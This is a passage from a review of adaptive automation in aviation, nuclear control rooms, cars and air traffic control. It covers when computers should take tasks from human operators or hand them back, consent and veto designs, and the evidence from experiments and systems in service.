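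The studies may disagree partly because a brief deficit is easy to miss. In one Navy experiment that Morrison summarises, people did three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, handed one to the computer for 10 minutes, then took it back for another 10. The researchers called this a short cycle and found no deficit when people took the task back. Tracking improved while the computer handled the gauges or the fuel.

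A 10-minute average can hide a deficit that lasts only a few seconds. If someone performs 20 percent worse for the first 30 seconds and normally after that, her 10-minute average falls by only 1 percent. So although the result is good evidence against a lasting loss of skill, it is weak evidence against a brief one.

Ballas and colleagues compared people's performance in the first few seconds after they resumed a task with their performance a minute later. The 20 participants used a joystick to chase an enemy aircraft while also judging whether other aircraft and missile sites were hostile. The computer took over the judging whenever the chase became difficult and handed it back when the chase became easier.

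Ballas and colleagues expected the deficit to depend on the display. One display resembled a radar screen, where people watched symbols move and touched the one they wanted to classify. Another listed the targets in a table and took answers from a keypad, and two more combined these features. The team reasoned that people could follow the situation more easily on the radar-like screen while the computer was in charge, and so would resume the task more quickly. The results supported this, although touching the screen had some bad effects on the joystick task. Only five people used each display, so the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that the deficit depends partly on what operators can see while the computer is doing the task.

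Ruff and Calhoun describe a related result for operators who switch between drones. Cutting straight from one drone's camera to the other's is quickest, but operators made better decisions about where to point the second camera when the picture first zoomed out to an overhead view and then zoomed in, which took several seconds. Although this aid changed what operators saw and did not take over any of their work, the slower transition helped them start better with the second drone.

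The effect of unpredictable switching probably also depends on the task. A warning light means the same thing whenever the operator looks at it, but whether a fuel pump should be running depends on how full the tanks are and what the other pumps are doing. Someone who takes back the fuel task therefore has to work out what has happened in the meantime. People in the Navy experiments were already significantly worse at supervising automation on tasks like fuel management than on tasks like watching gauges, so they would probably understand the situation less well when they resumed a task like fuel management.

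Rowan's third study suggests that a switch can be demanding even if performance doesn't drop. The conditions changed every five minutes, and participants' pupils were larger in the 5, 15 and 30 seconds after a change than in the same length of time before it. Over 60 seconds, the difference was no longer significant. Task scores did not change significantly around the switches. Rowan concludes that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, even when its purpose is to lower it.

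Thirty seconds is probably an upper estimate, because a burst of effort that lasted only 10 seconds would also raise the 30-second average. Pupils also widened after radio calls, including calls to other aircraft that the participant could ignore, so part of the response may be a reaction to any sudden event. The amount of work also changed at some of the same moments as the tracking.

Pupil size wasn't a very dependable measure of workload in this study. People rated their workload at 51 percent of their maximum with manual tracking and 37 percent with automatic tracking, but their pupil size did not differ significantly. Rowan writes that the ratings confirmed the cost of switching, but the dissertation compares them only between easy and hard work and between manual and automatic tracking, not before and after a switch.

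Rowan went on to add the cost to a computer model of workload. In this model, manual tracking has a demand of 11.3 units, watching automatic tracking has a demand of 1.67, and adjusting to a switch adds 7.6. The last figure comes from the software's standard ratings, not from the experiment. But if it is roughly right, if the demands simply add up and if each adjustment lasts 30 seconds, we can work out how long the computer must keep the task before the relief makes up for the two switches:

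break-even time = (2 × 30 × 7.6) ÷ (11.3 − 1.67) ≈ 47 seconds

Pressing the button gave students in Bailey and colleagues' study 10 seconds of automatic tracking, which would be far short of this break-even time. If an adjustment takes only 10 seconds, the break-even time drops to about 16 seconds.

By the same estimate, switching every half-hour or so takes very little adjustment time. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's 1996 experiment, 10 minutes of manual work after 40 minutes of automation made people better at monitoring. In a Navy experiment with the same timing, participants' monitoring declined again after the manual period at about the same rate as before, so people would need to take the task back regularly, perhaps once every 50 minutes. Each 50-minute cycle would include two switches, which together would take at most a minute of adjustment.

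### When the task bounces back and forth

An adaptive system can cause a switch just by helping. Suppose it scores the demand on the operator, starts helping when the score rises above 70 and stops when it falls below 60. When the score reaches 75, the computer takes over some of the work, which lowers the score by 20 points to 55. The help then stops, the score returns to 75 and the help starts again. If the score responds immediately and the system checks it every two seconds, the work could change hands 30 times a minute even though its difficulty stays the same.

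This happens whenever the demand without help is between 70 and 80. A lower threshold for stopping prevents it:

| Demand without help | Score with help | If help stops below 60 | If help stops below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | Help stops and stays off | Help stops and stays off |
| 75 | 55 | Help stops, then starts again | Help stays on |
| 85 | 65 | Help stays on | Help stays on |

The gap between the two thresholds must be at least as large as the drop in score from the help. Here that drop is 20 points, so help that starts above 70 should not stop until the score falls below 50.

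In practice, the gap has to be larger than 20. With a gap of exactly 20, the help can still start at 71 and stop at 69 when demand hovers around 70. Lowering the second threshold to 45 prevents this, but the operator then doesn't get the work back until demand falls to 65. While demand falls from 70 to 65, the automation keeps doing work that she would normally handle alone.

The relief also varies from person to person. With the second threshold at 45, an operator whose score drops 30 points with the help would have the old problem again, since a demand of 72 would fall to 42. One whose score drops only 5 points would keep the help until demand without it fell below 50, long after she had stopped needing it. To fit the gap to each operator, a designer has to measure how much the help lowers that operator's score.

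The other solution is a minimum time between switches, like the 20-second pause that Afergan and colleagues built into their drone system. A one-minute minimum would limit the system above to one switch a minute, but it could still hand the work back and forth every minute. It would also delay help in an emergency. If demand shot up 10 seconds after the help had stopped, the operator would have to wait another 50 seconds.

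If the minimum time applied only to stopping, help could start at once, but in the example the computer would keep the work for a minute, return it for two seconds and then take it away again. A minimum time works best with a gap wide enough to prevent most unnecessary switches.

Honeywell met this problem when it built a system to help soldiers based on signals from their brains and bodies. *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context* (Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow, 2005) points out that once the help has lowered a soldier's workload, the signals no longer show how hard the situation is. A system that stops helping because the soldier seems relaxed could hand a task back at a very difficult moment.

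Their solution was to start the help according to the signals but stop it according to the task. The Communications Scheduler stopped holding back messages when the soldier indicated he had caught up on the deferred ones, and directions to a destination stopped when he arrived. This avoids having to guess how much relief the help gives, but it doesn't work for jobs without a recognisable end, such as tracking a target.

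The signals also fluctuated rapidly by themselves. Mathan and colleagues combined several of them and planned to use the most common reading over a period of time instead of the latest one, although this would add some delay.

Thirteen experienced video game players tested the system in a virtual battlefield. They responded to twice as many messages with the scheduler as without it. The study compared help with no help, so it doesn't show how much the stopping rule contributed.

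It is less clear how much harm rapid switching does than how to prevent it. The nine people whose tracking task switched on a fixed schedule performed best when it switched every 15 seconds, but they also found that schedule the most demanding. Tracking is easy to take over at any moment because the person only needs to know the target's position. Rapid switching would probably do more harm in a task like managing fuel.

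### Provoking or avoiding a switch

An operator who learns what triggers a change in automation can cause it deliberately. Under Miller's weighted rule, one slow response was enough to raise the level of automation, so an operator who wanted more help with the images only had to wait about 10 seconds before clicking on a red aircraft. On the warship, an officer who didn't want to identify a track could leave it until it came close enough for the system to deal with it.

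This makes an adaptive system partly adaptable, but with a bad control, because the operator has to neglect something to get help. It also makes the trigger's evidence unreliable, since a slow click no longer means that she is overloaded.

Operators might also try to stop the level of automation from rising. Some of Sauer's participants may have felt that each increase marked them as failing, and operators who feel this way have a reason to rush through the tasks the system scores. Miller's rule counted only time, so a person could keep the level down by answering quickly and carelessly. Bodily signals are harder to manipulate, but slow breathing can still change heart-rate variability.

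There is little evidence that people do this. The drone operator who rushed through the warning lights kept the automation low, but rushed because those tasks were easy, not to influence the system. Despite their subject, Rowan's studies don't help here because the switches came at fixed times that participants couldn't change.

Researchers could test this directly by explaining the trigger to only half of the participants and seeing whether that group's performance shifted between the tasks the system scored and those it did not. People who work with a system for months would probably figure out the rule on their own, so short experiments are likely to understate the problem.

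### Should a switch be accurate or predictable?

A simple trigger is easy to predict but may often fire at the wrong moment, while a more accurate one may be hard to predict. Researchers have studied this tradeoff more directly in computer menus than in automation.

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere had 27 people use three menus that differed in how their top four items were set. In one menu these items stayed the same, in another the user chose them, and in the third the computer changed them to match what the person had used often or recently. People were significantly faster with the fixed menu than with the one the computer changed. One likely reason is that people learn where a command is and have to search again when it moves. Most participants preferred to choose the items themselves.

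In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Krzysztof Gajos and colleagues (2008) independently varied how often an interface offered the command a person wanted (accuracy) and how easily the person could predict what it would offer (predictability). People were more satisfied when either improved. Contrary to the team's expectations, accuracy had the larger effect on how well people performed and how much they used the suggestions.

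If the same holds for automation, a more accurate trigger could be worth some loss of predictability. But using a menu is only partly comparable to controlling a task. A person sees straight away when a menu offers the wrong command, loses perhaps a second and still issues every command herself. She may not notice when a computer takes over the steering, as 15 of Rowan's participants did not, and any harm can grow until she does. She also has to resume steering later, which has no equivalent in a menu.

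People also open menus often enough to learn how they change, whereas a switch meant for emergencies may happen too rarely for anyone to get used to it. The menu results are a reasonable guide to small display changes, such as reordering a soldier's messages, but a much weaker guide to handing over the controls of an aircraft. Predictability probably deserves more weight in that case than Gajos and colleagues' findings suggest.

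## Should the system ask before it switches?

A switch is easier to predict if the system announces it first, and easier still if the system waits for the operator's permission. Both take time and attention, which she may not have when she most needs help. Designers can choose from several arrangements:

| Design | What the system does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Suggests a switch, which she makes herself | No switch |
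| Consent | Makes the switch once she approves it | No switch |
| Veto | Makes the switch after a set time unless she refuses | Switch after the wait |
| Notice | Announces the switch and makes it | Switch almost at once |
| Report | Makes the switch and tells her afterwards | Switch at once |

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, and two colleagues added the "notice" design to Sheridan's scale in 1997. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, calls it level 6.5, between veto and report. It is meant for emergencies when the system has to act but shouldn't surprise people.

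Asking the operator to consent to each switch interrupts her more than letting her veto it. If nine switches in ten are right, she has to answer all ten requests for consent, but with a veto she has to respond only to the wrong one. The veto saves her nine replies, though she still has to consider all ten switches. It also makes responsibility harder to establish, because an operator who doesn't use her veto may have agreed with the switch or may not have noticed the message.

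Few studies compare these designs directly. *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a 1993 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues that found a slight disadvantage when the computer switched without approval. It also describes a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The veto design completed the procedure soonest on average, but the report design gave the operator the least workload. The simulation involved no people, so its results depend on its assumptions about how operators behave.

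### An engine failure during take-off

In Inagaki's best-known example, whether a person or a machine should decide can change within seconds. An aircraft is accelerating along the runway when an alert indicates that an engine has failed. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. Pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start to brake.

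Inagaki (2000), in *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions*, built a probability model of this decision. It makes three main assumptions:

- The alert can be false.
- The pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure.
- Wrong and late decisions cause losses that depend on the situation.

The model compares the expected loss, given that the alert has sounded, when different parties have authority:

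expected loss = sum of (probability of each outcome × loss from that outcome)

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an unnecessary stop does 20 units of harm and braking too late does 100. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert before V1. The pilot recognises half of the false alerts and always stops for a real failure. The pilot has time to do this far below V1, but just before V1 there is a 5 percent chance that the pilot hesitates and brakes too late.

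If 10 percent of alerts are false, the computer's expected loss is 0.10 × 20 = 2. Just before V1, the pilot's is (0.05 × 100) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 20) = 5.95. The other results follow in the same way:

| Speed | False alerts | Loss if the computer decides | Loss if the pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Far below V1 | 60% | 12 | 6 |
| Just before V1 | 10% | 2 | 5.95 |
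| Just before V1 | 60% | 12 | 10.7 |

Far below V1, the pilot should decide because she has time to catch some of the false alerts. Just before V1, the computer should decide if the alert is reliable, because hesitation is so costly. If most alerts are false, the pilot is the better choice even then. (The example gives an unnecessary stop the same cost at both speeds. Stopping from a high speed is more dangerous, so this favours the computer just before V1.)

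Inagaki proved that, in his full model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it just below V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, who should have it depends on the situation.

This is a proof about the model, so its practical value depends on good estimates of how often alerts are false and how often pilots hesitate. The three assumptions also leave out any confusion a change of authority might cause. A pilot who isn't sure whether the computer is about to brake could lose part of the second the arrangement was meant to save.

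A clearer message might let the pilot keep authority. An "Engine failure" alert means the pilot should stop if the plane has not reached V1 and go if it has, so the pilot has to interpret the alert before acting. In Inagaki's model, the pilot could have authority throughout only if the display gave more direct help, such as "Go" or "Abort". *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reported an experiment in which these messages worked better than the conventional one. But according to the 2003 chapter, people's decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority moved between person and computer.

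### Should a car warn the driver or brake?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyse a similar problem in driving, where the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. The computer must detect the danger and then the driver's failure to brake. It can then warn her or apply the brakes itself.

A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

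chance of prevention = chance of detecting the danger × chance of noticing that the driver isn't braking × chance that she responds to the warning

Automatic braking doesn't need the third step. If the three steps have a 95, 99 and 70 percent chance of succeeding, a warning prevents about 66 percent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents about 94 percent.

False alarms are equally frequent in both designs, but an unnecessary warning annoys the driver and may lead her to ignore the next one, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. As with overload alerts, most of the automatic braking could be unnecessary if real emergencies are rare.

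The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Waiting suits automatic braking better than a warning, because a warning has to leave the driver time to respond. So a system that asks first has to ask on weaker evidence than a system that can act by itself would need.

Inagaki and Sheridan also argue that it may be unwise to blame people for failing to act when they had too little time, just because they formally had full authority. If the system asked for consent in such a case, the driver would be responsible for an accident they had no real chance to prevent.

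### What happened when aviators could decline help

Vogl and colleagues ran the most detailed recent comparison of systems that ask before switching with systems that switch without asking. In their trial, 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, worked on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery.

A workload model triggered the help. The team had scored the workload of each of the 192 possible task combinations. During the session, the computer used these scores to estimate the workload over the last 10 seconds and, because the session was scripted, the next 5. If the workload rose above an upper limit, the computer chose the task whose automation would reduce it most. If it fell below a lower limit, the computer chose a task to return to manual control. A real cockpit has no script, so the help would probably be less well timed there.

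The automation was designed to score 85 percent on tracking and 80 percent on the other tasks, about as well as a novice or slightly better. Aviators therefore had a reason to keep some tasks for themselves.

Each aviator did four 10-minute sessions, which combined two kinds of handoff with two displays. In the voluntary sessions, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest handing over a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced sessions, the computer made these changes itself and the aviator could not reverse them. Two of the four sessions also had a panel that showed the estimated workload, the limits that triggered a change and some settings for the automation.

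The simulation stopped at intervals for questions on all three parts of situation awareness. The team also recorded heart activity, pupil size and where people looked.

Vogl and colleagues expected both the panel and voluntary handoffs to reduce workload and improve awareness and trust. They concluded that voluntary handoffs improved comprehension and trust but did not clearly change workload, and that the panel raised workload and reduced comprehension and prediction. They recommend voluntary handoffs without a permanent panel as the default.

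The averages in their own report support only part of this. The report gives the task scores a minus sign so that higher numbers mean more workload. Without the minus signs, higher is better for the three task scores and the three awareness scores below:

| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
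| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Awareness: what is happening | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Awareness: what it means | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness: what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The case for voluntary handoffs is fairly strong. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with them and 0.64 without (p < 0.001), and radio scores were also much higher. Part of the comprehension difference may be because one question was about which tasks had been automatic in the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who approved each change. That knowledge is still useful because it helps prevent mode errors.

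Having a choice about handoffs also made pilots slightly worse at answering questions about what was happening at that moment (0.56 with a choice, 0.64 without one, p = 0.02). Considering each suggestion may have taken their attention away from the gauges.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Neither score on the trust questionnaire differed significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs. Vogl and colleagues infer greater trust in the voluntary sessions mainly from where people looked, since people spent less time watching automated tasks when they had chosen to hand them over. The difference was clearest for the fuel task, which took about 13 percent of their looking time while it was automated in the voluntary sessions and 26 percent in the forced ones. But less watching could also be complacency, since the automation made mistakes, and people in the forced sessions had a good reason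 to keep checking because their tasks changed hands without warning.

The claim that the panel raised workload conflicts with the averages. Neither of the two workload ratings differed significantly between the displays. Multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score did differ significantly, and both were better with the panel. The combined statistical test shows that the displays differed, but this kind of test doesn't show which was harder. Vogl and colleagues may have misread the minus signs, or the table may be wrong. Either way, the study is not good evidence that explaining the automation makes work harder.

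The panel reduced average comprehension from 0.78 to 0.70 (p = 0.006). But prediction rose from 0.29 to 0.63 (p < 0.001), although the report's summary describes prediction as better without the panel. On these averages, voluntary handoffs with the panel look at least as good as those without it.

### Should the automation explain itself?

The usual advice is that the system should ask before it switches. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review from the same laboratory (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), recommends giving pilots clear explanations of the automation's decisions, especially when a task passes between pilot and machine, and ample warning before they have to take a task back. The Army trial conflicts with this advice less than its report suggests, but the drop in comprehension still needs explaining.

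The panel's content is a likely reason for the higher prediction scores and lower comprehension scores. The panel showed how close the workload was to a limit, which could help an aviator predict the next switch but was less useful for understanding what the automation had done to the fuel or the radio. The prediction questions are an imperfect test of this, because one was about how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, which had nothing to do with the automation.

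Another possible reason is that the panel competed for attention. With it on screen, aviators looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often. Their tracking scores did not get worse, so they may have been able to spare those glances. Vogl and colleagues suggest keeping explanations for training, quieter periods or moments when the pilot asks for them. This is plausible, but the trial had no quiet condition and no display that aviators could open on request. The aviators had also practiced only briefly with the panel, and it might interfere less as they gained experience.

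The type of handoff seems to have mattered too, since the panel lowered comprehension by 13 points with forced handoffs but only 3 points with voluntary ones. An aviator who could accept or decline a change could use information about it, but with forced handoffs the panel was one more thing to watch and gave her much less to act on. Designers should therefore decide what the operator can do with an explanation before deciding how much to explain.

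### Letting either side start a change

Some designs let the operator and the system share the decision. *Best of Both Worlds* (De Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, 2013) describes the Adaptive Interface Management System, which lets one person control and monitor several unmanned vehicles. The system combines delegation with an adaptive interface, and it uses a "mixed-initiative" language to describe the team of people and machines, meaning that either side can start a change.

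The design resembles the earlier one by Freedy and colleagues, in which the operator could change how much the vehicles did by themselves and the interface selected the information she needed for her current task. The operator decides who does the work, while the system makes smaller decisions about what to display.

De Visser and colleagues tested people's understanding of the team language and their trust in the automation. Participants accurately remembered who was responsible for each role and trusted the automation to the right degree. This is encouraging because shared control can easily leave people unsure who is doing what, but the results don't show whether the design improves missions compared with a purely adaptive or adaptable one.

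The operator can also share authority by giving consent in advance. Inagaki (2005) gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust but didn't retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft. Almost no pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together. Inagaki argues that automation could retract the brakes without asking if the pilot had approved this kind of action beforehand. The system then doesn't have to question the pilot during the emergency, but this works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen.

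### Five choices for the designer

The time available limits how much notice the system can give before it switches. An airliner's collision-avoidance system usually gives its advice 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A car may have only a few seconds in total, so a 5-second veto period that could be reasonable in an airliner could be useless in a car.

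Asking before a switch makes most sense when the operator has time to answer and knows something the system doesn't. If neither is true, asking mainly adds delay. For urgent actions that are easy to define, having the operator consent in advance is a reasonable compromise.

**Can the operator override the switch?** Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish between soft and hard protection. If a driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car, soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but she can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection ignores her steering for a while. Hard protection is safer when the driver is wrong, but she can't override it when the computer is wrong.

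Two accidents that Inagaki describes show the difficulty. In 1994, an Airbus pilot landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He then pushed the controls to descend without correctly cancelling the command. The autopilot counteracted his push, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. An override should therefore work through the action that a person under pressure is likely to take. But in 2002, two airliners collided over southern Germany after both crews descended. One crew was following its collision-avoidance system, while the other had been told by its system to climb. The two systems had coordinated their advice, so when one crew overrode its system, the other system's advice failed too.

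If the operator doesn't answer, a system that needs consent leaves the work as it is, while one that allows a veto goes ahead with the switch. Operators may not answer because they are overloaded or tired. In a 1993 experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, tired people were less likely to turn on automation even when they were supposed to. A system meant to protect people in that state shouldn't depend on their reply. One ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft warns the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

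The rule for handing a task back to the operator should be stricter than the rule for taking it from her, because if she misses the handback, nobody is doing the task. The system should therefore keep the task until she confirms that she has it. If it can no longer do the task and she still hasn't replied, it needs a safe way to stop or simplify the work.

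## Where is adaptive automation used outside the laboratory?

A few systems in service already take control without asking. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the field in 2020 and found that few adaptive systems had reached real operations, so designers had little experience to learn from. The systems that do take control mostly respond to an event and don't measure the operator's state.

### Military cockpits

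The clearest example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US F-16 and F-35 fighters. Pilots may fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted or disoriented, or have passed out from a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The Auto GCAS software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it pulls the aircraft up at the last instant. Because a predicted collision triggers it, the system works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious or looking at the wrong instrument. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, explains that the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system. Thuloweit's *Testers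 at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that a trainee who passed out in an F-16 survived after the system acted, and later met the test team.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may include a later rescue.

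AFRL also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of deaths from flying into the ground, or about 74 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths. The count of rescues can't confirm this estimate because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out any unnecessary pull-ups.

A much broader system reached flight tests in the 1990s under the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army demonstration programme for a two-seat attack helicopter. Christopher Miller, one of the designers of Playbook, and Matthew Hannen described its Cockpit Information Manager in 1999. This software used the crew's actions and the state of the mission to infer what the crew were trying to do. It then chose what to display and could move some tasks between the two crew members and the computer. A row of buttons showed its estimate of what each of them was doing, and the crew could press the buttons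 to correct it. A model of the crew's intentions therefore triggered the changes, many of which were to the display.

Pilots still often select the automation themselves, and Vogl and colleagues treat systems that sense a pilot's state as a future development. Designers still need a reliable way to tell from that state when the machine should take over. The machine's ability to fly is not the main obstacle, since a Black Hawk helicopter flew fully autonomously in 2022.

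### Nuclear control rooms

O'Hara and Higgins describe three nuclear examples. One is a control system in General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which utilities have built in Japan. Operators choose whether to run the plant themselves, follow the computer's guidance or let the computer carry out the actions. The system is therefore mainly adaptable, but it automatically returns to manual control after an emergency shutdown or another major disturbance.

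This event trigger gives people more work at a demanding moment, the opposite of what Rouse proposed. That makes some sense because the system is meant for normal operations and can't change the settings of safety equipment. But operators have to be ready to take over just when the plant is behaving unusually.

The French electricity company EdF built a prototype called FITNESS, which ran on a plant simulator and let operators choose how much of a procedure to automate while carrying it out. Nobody published a test of whether it helped.

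The third example comes from a 2016 visit to NuScale Power, a US company that was designing a plant with up to 12 small reactors. A minimum crew of six would run all 12 from one control room, which works out to one person for every two reactors. The computer would start up a reactor in stages and wait after each stage for the operators to check the result. It would also recommend changes to the amount of boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and the operators could accept, modify or reject each recommendation.

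Two other NuScale features used event triggers. When a reactor shut down unexpectedly, the system would silence its alarms so that the crew could concentrate on the important ones. A large display would also rearrange itself to show information about the problem. O'Hara and Higgins say that the operator commanded all the systems they found, but these two features were exceptions. Both are modest, since one takes over a small chore and the other changes only the display.

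### What guidance do designers have?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had five guidelines on adaptive automation in 2020:

- Define in advance what the person and the machine each do at every setting.
- Give the operator controls for changing the automation.
- Announce an automatic change early enough for the operator to override it.
- Show what triggered the change and what is now different.
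- Confirm that the change has happened.

These guidelines would help prevent mode errors, but they don't specify where to set a threshold, how many settings an operator can keep track of, or how long each setting should last. Guidance from other US agencies had similar gaps. The Federal Aviation Administration had nine guidelines. Under one of them, automation should step in when the user "ignores a critical amount of information", but the guideline doesn't define how much is critical.

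In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2020) checked whether NRC staff could use the existing guidance to review an adaptive system. They found it adequate for some matters, such as how operators monitor the automation and detect its failures, but inadequate for judging the triggers and the different settings.

The gap seems to remain. NRC staff repeated the need for more guidance in a review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The NRC then revised its main guide to control-room design, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), but the guide does not list the automation section among those updated, apart from general changes to wording and format.

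The NRC also finalised Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, in 2026. According to NRC guidance for reviewers, the rule requires applicants to describe the roles of staff and automation, but reviewers still seem to have little to help them judge a trigger for changing those roles.

### Cars

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to monitor the driver. Drowsiness warnings became compulsory in all new cars in July 2024. Distraction warnings became compulsory for new models at the same time, with a deadline of July 2026 for all new cars.

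Systems that detect drowsiness can use the driver's steering, while those that detect distraction follow her gaze with a camera. Under the detailed rules, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour or more must warn the driver if she looks away from the road, for instance towards her lap, for 3.5 seconds. At 20 to 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is 6 seconds.

These systems only warn a drowsy or distracted driver and don't change what the car does. The same law also requires automatic emergency braking, which can apply the brakes when a collision is imminent.

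Monitoring can have a stronger effect in cars that steer themselves under the driver's supervision. United Nations Regulation 171, which European countries have applied since 2024, requires these cars to check that the driver is paying attention and to warn her if she isn't. The car takes over only if she ignores a series of increasingly strong warnings, and it must then bring itself to a stop.

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose going further and adjusting a car's automation continuously. They score the driver's and the car's available capacity from 0 to 1, and call whatever is missing from 1 a deficit. For a road of fixed difficulty,

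combined deficit = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1

Suppose the driver scores 0.7 and the car 0.5. Their deficits are 0.3 and 0.5, so the combined deficit is −0.2, meaning they have capacity to spare. If drowsiness reduces the driver's score to 0.4, the combined deficit rises to 0.1. They can no longer drive safely together, and the car may need to stop.

The sum assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly. If both can keep to the lane but neither notices a cyclist, adding their scores hides the danger. More automation may also make the driver less attentive, which would change her score. Halin and colleagues present the idea as a theoretical proposal and say researchers still need ways to estimate the scores.

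### Air traffic control

In March 2025, four air traffic controllers in Madrid tested CODA, a European research system that helps decide which flights a controller should hand to an AI assistant. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, writes that a combination of traffic, tasks and the controller's mental state triggers the system. The team measured mental state with EEG. CODA also predicted how all three would change so that it could offer help before the controller was overloaded.

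At the low setting, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high setting, CODA automatically assigned flights to the assistant, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle on the radar screen marked the assistant's flights.

Bonelli reports less stress and fatigue, better situation awareness and fewer conflicts between aircraft during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, partly because the controllers had to learn the system and monitor the assistant's flights. However, a news item from the CODA project says that workload improved too.

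Four people are too few to show whether CODA helps. Even if CODA had no effect, all four would improve on a given measure by chance about one time in 16, and the team used many measures. The project also places CODA at the second of nine levels of technological readiness, far from an operational system.

In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) restrict the adaptive system to tasks that aren't critical to safety and leave the controller responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Even at its most active setting, the system must announce what it is doing and allow a veto.

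### Why have event triggers gone further?

Sorting the main systems by trigger shows the pattern:

| System | Trigger | What changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Predicted crash into the ground | Computer takes the controls | In service |
| Automatic emergency braking | Imminent collision | Car brakes | In service |
| Drowsiness and distraction warnings | Driver's steering or gaze | Nothing but a warning | In service |
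| Emergency stop in cars with assisted steering | Inattention, then no response to warnings | Car stops | In service |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | Model of the crew's intentions | Displays and some tasks | Demonstrated in flight |
| CODA | Traffic, tasks and EEG | Who handles a flight | Small simulator trial |
| DEV | Driver, road and car | Car's level of automation | Proposal |

False alarms probably explain much of it. A system that checks a controller for overload every 30 seconds and is wrong in only 1 percent of normal periods would make about 10 unnecessary switches in an eight-hour shift with no overload. Auto GCAS can avoid most false alarms by waiting until a pilot in control would almost certainly have pulled up, but overload has no such obvious last moment to act. The emergency stop in cars instead gives an attentive driver time to respond to a mistaken warning.

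Certification is easier when someone can check whether the trigger was right. Engineers can tell from flight data whether an aircraft would have hit the ground, but they can't tell as clearly whether a controller was overloaded. Regulators can still approve a measure of a person's state if they define it by something visible, as the European rules do with glance length. Missing guidance is a weaker explanation, since the gaps in the NRC's guidance affect event triggers too.

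Having to wear sensors is a practical obstacle to using EEG outside the laboratory. O'Hara and Higgins expected difficulty recording bodily signals from operators working in a control room. But discomfort can't fully explain the limited use of adaptive automation, because cameras can monitor drivers without being worn, and the European requirements for drowsiness and distraction systems still require only a warning.

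Liability may affect whether adaptive automation is used, but the evidence is thin. Designing a system to warn the driver instead of taking over could reflect concern about who would be responsible for a mistaken takeover, or equally about the mistake itself. The CODA team lists liability among the things its strategy must consider, but this doesn't show that liability has kept any system out of service.

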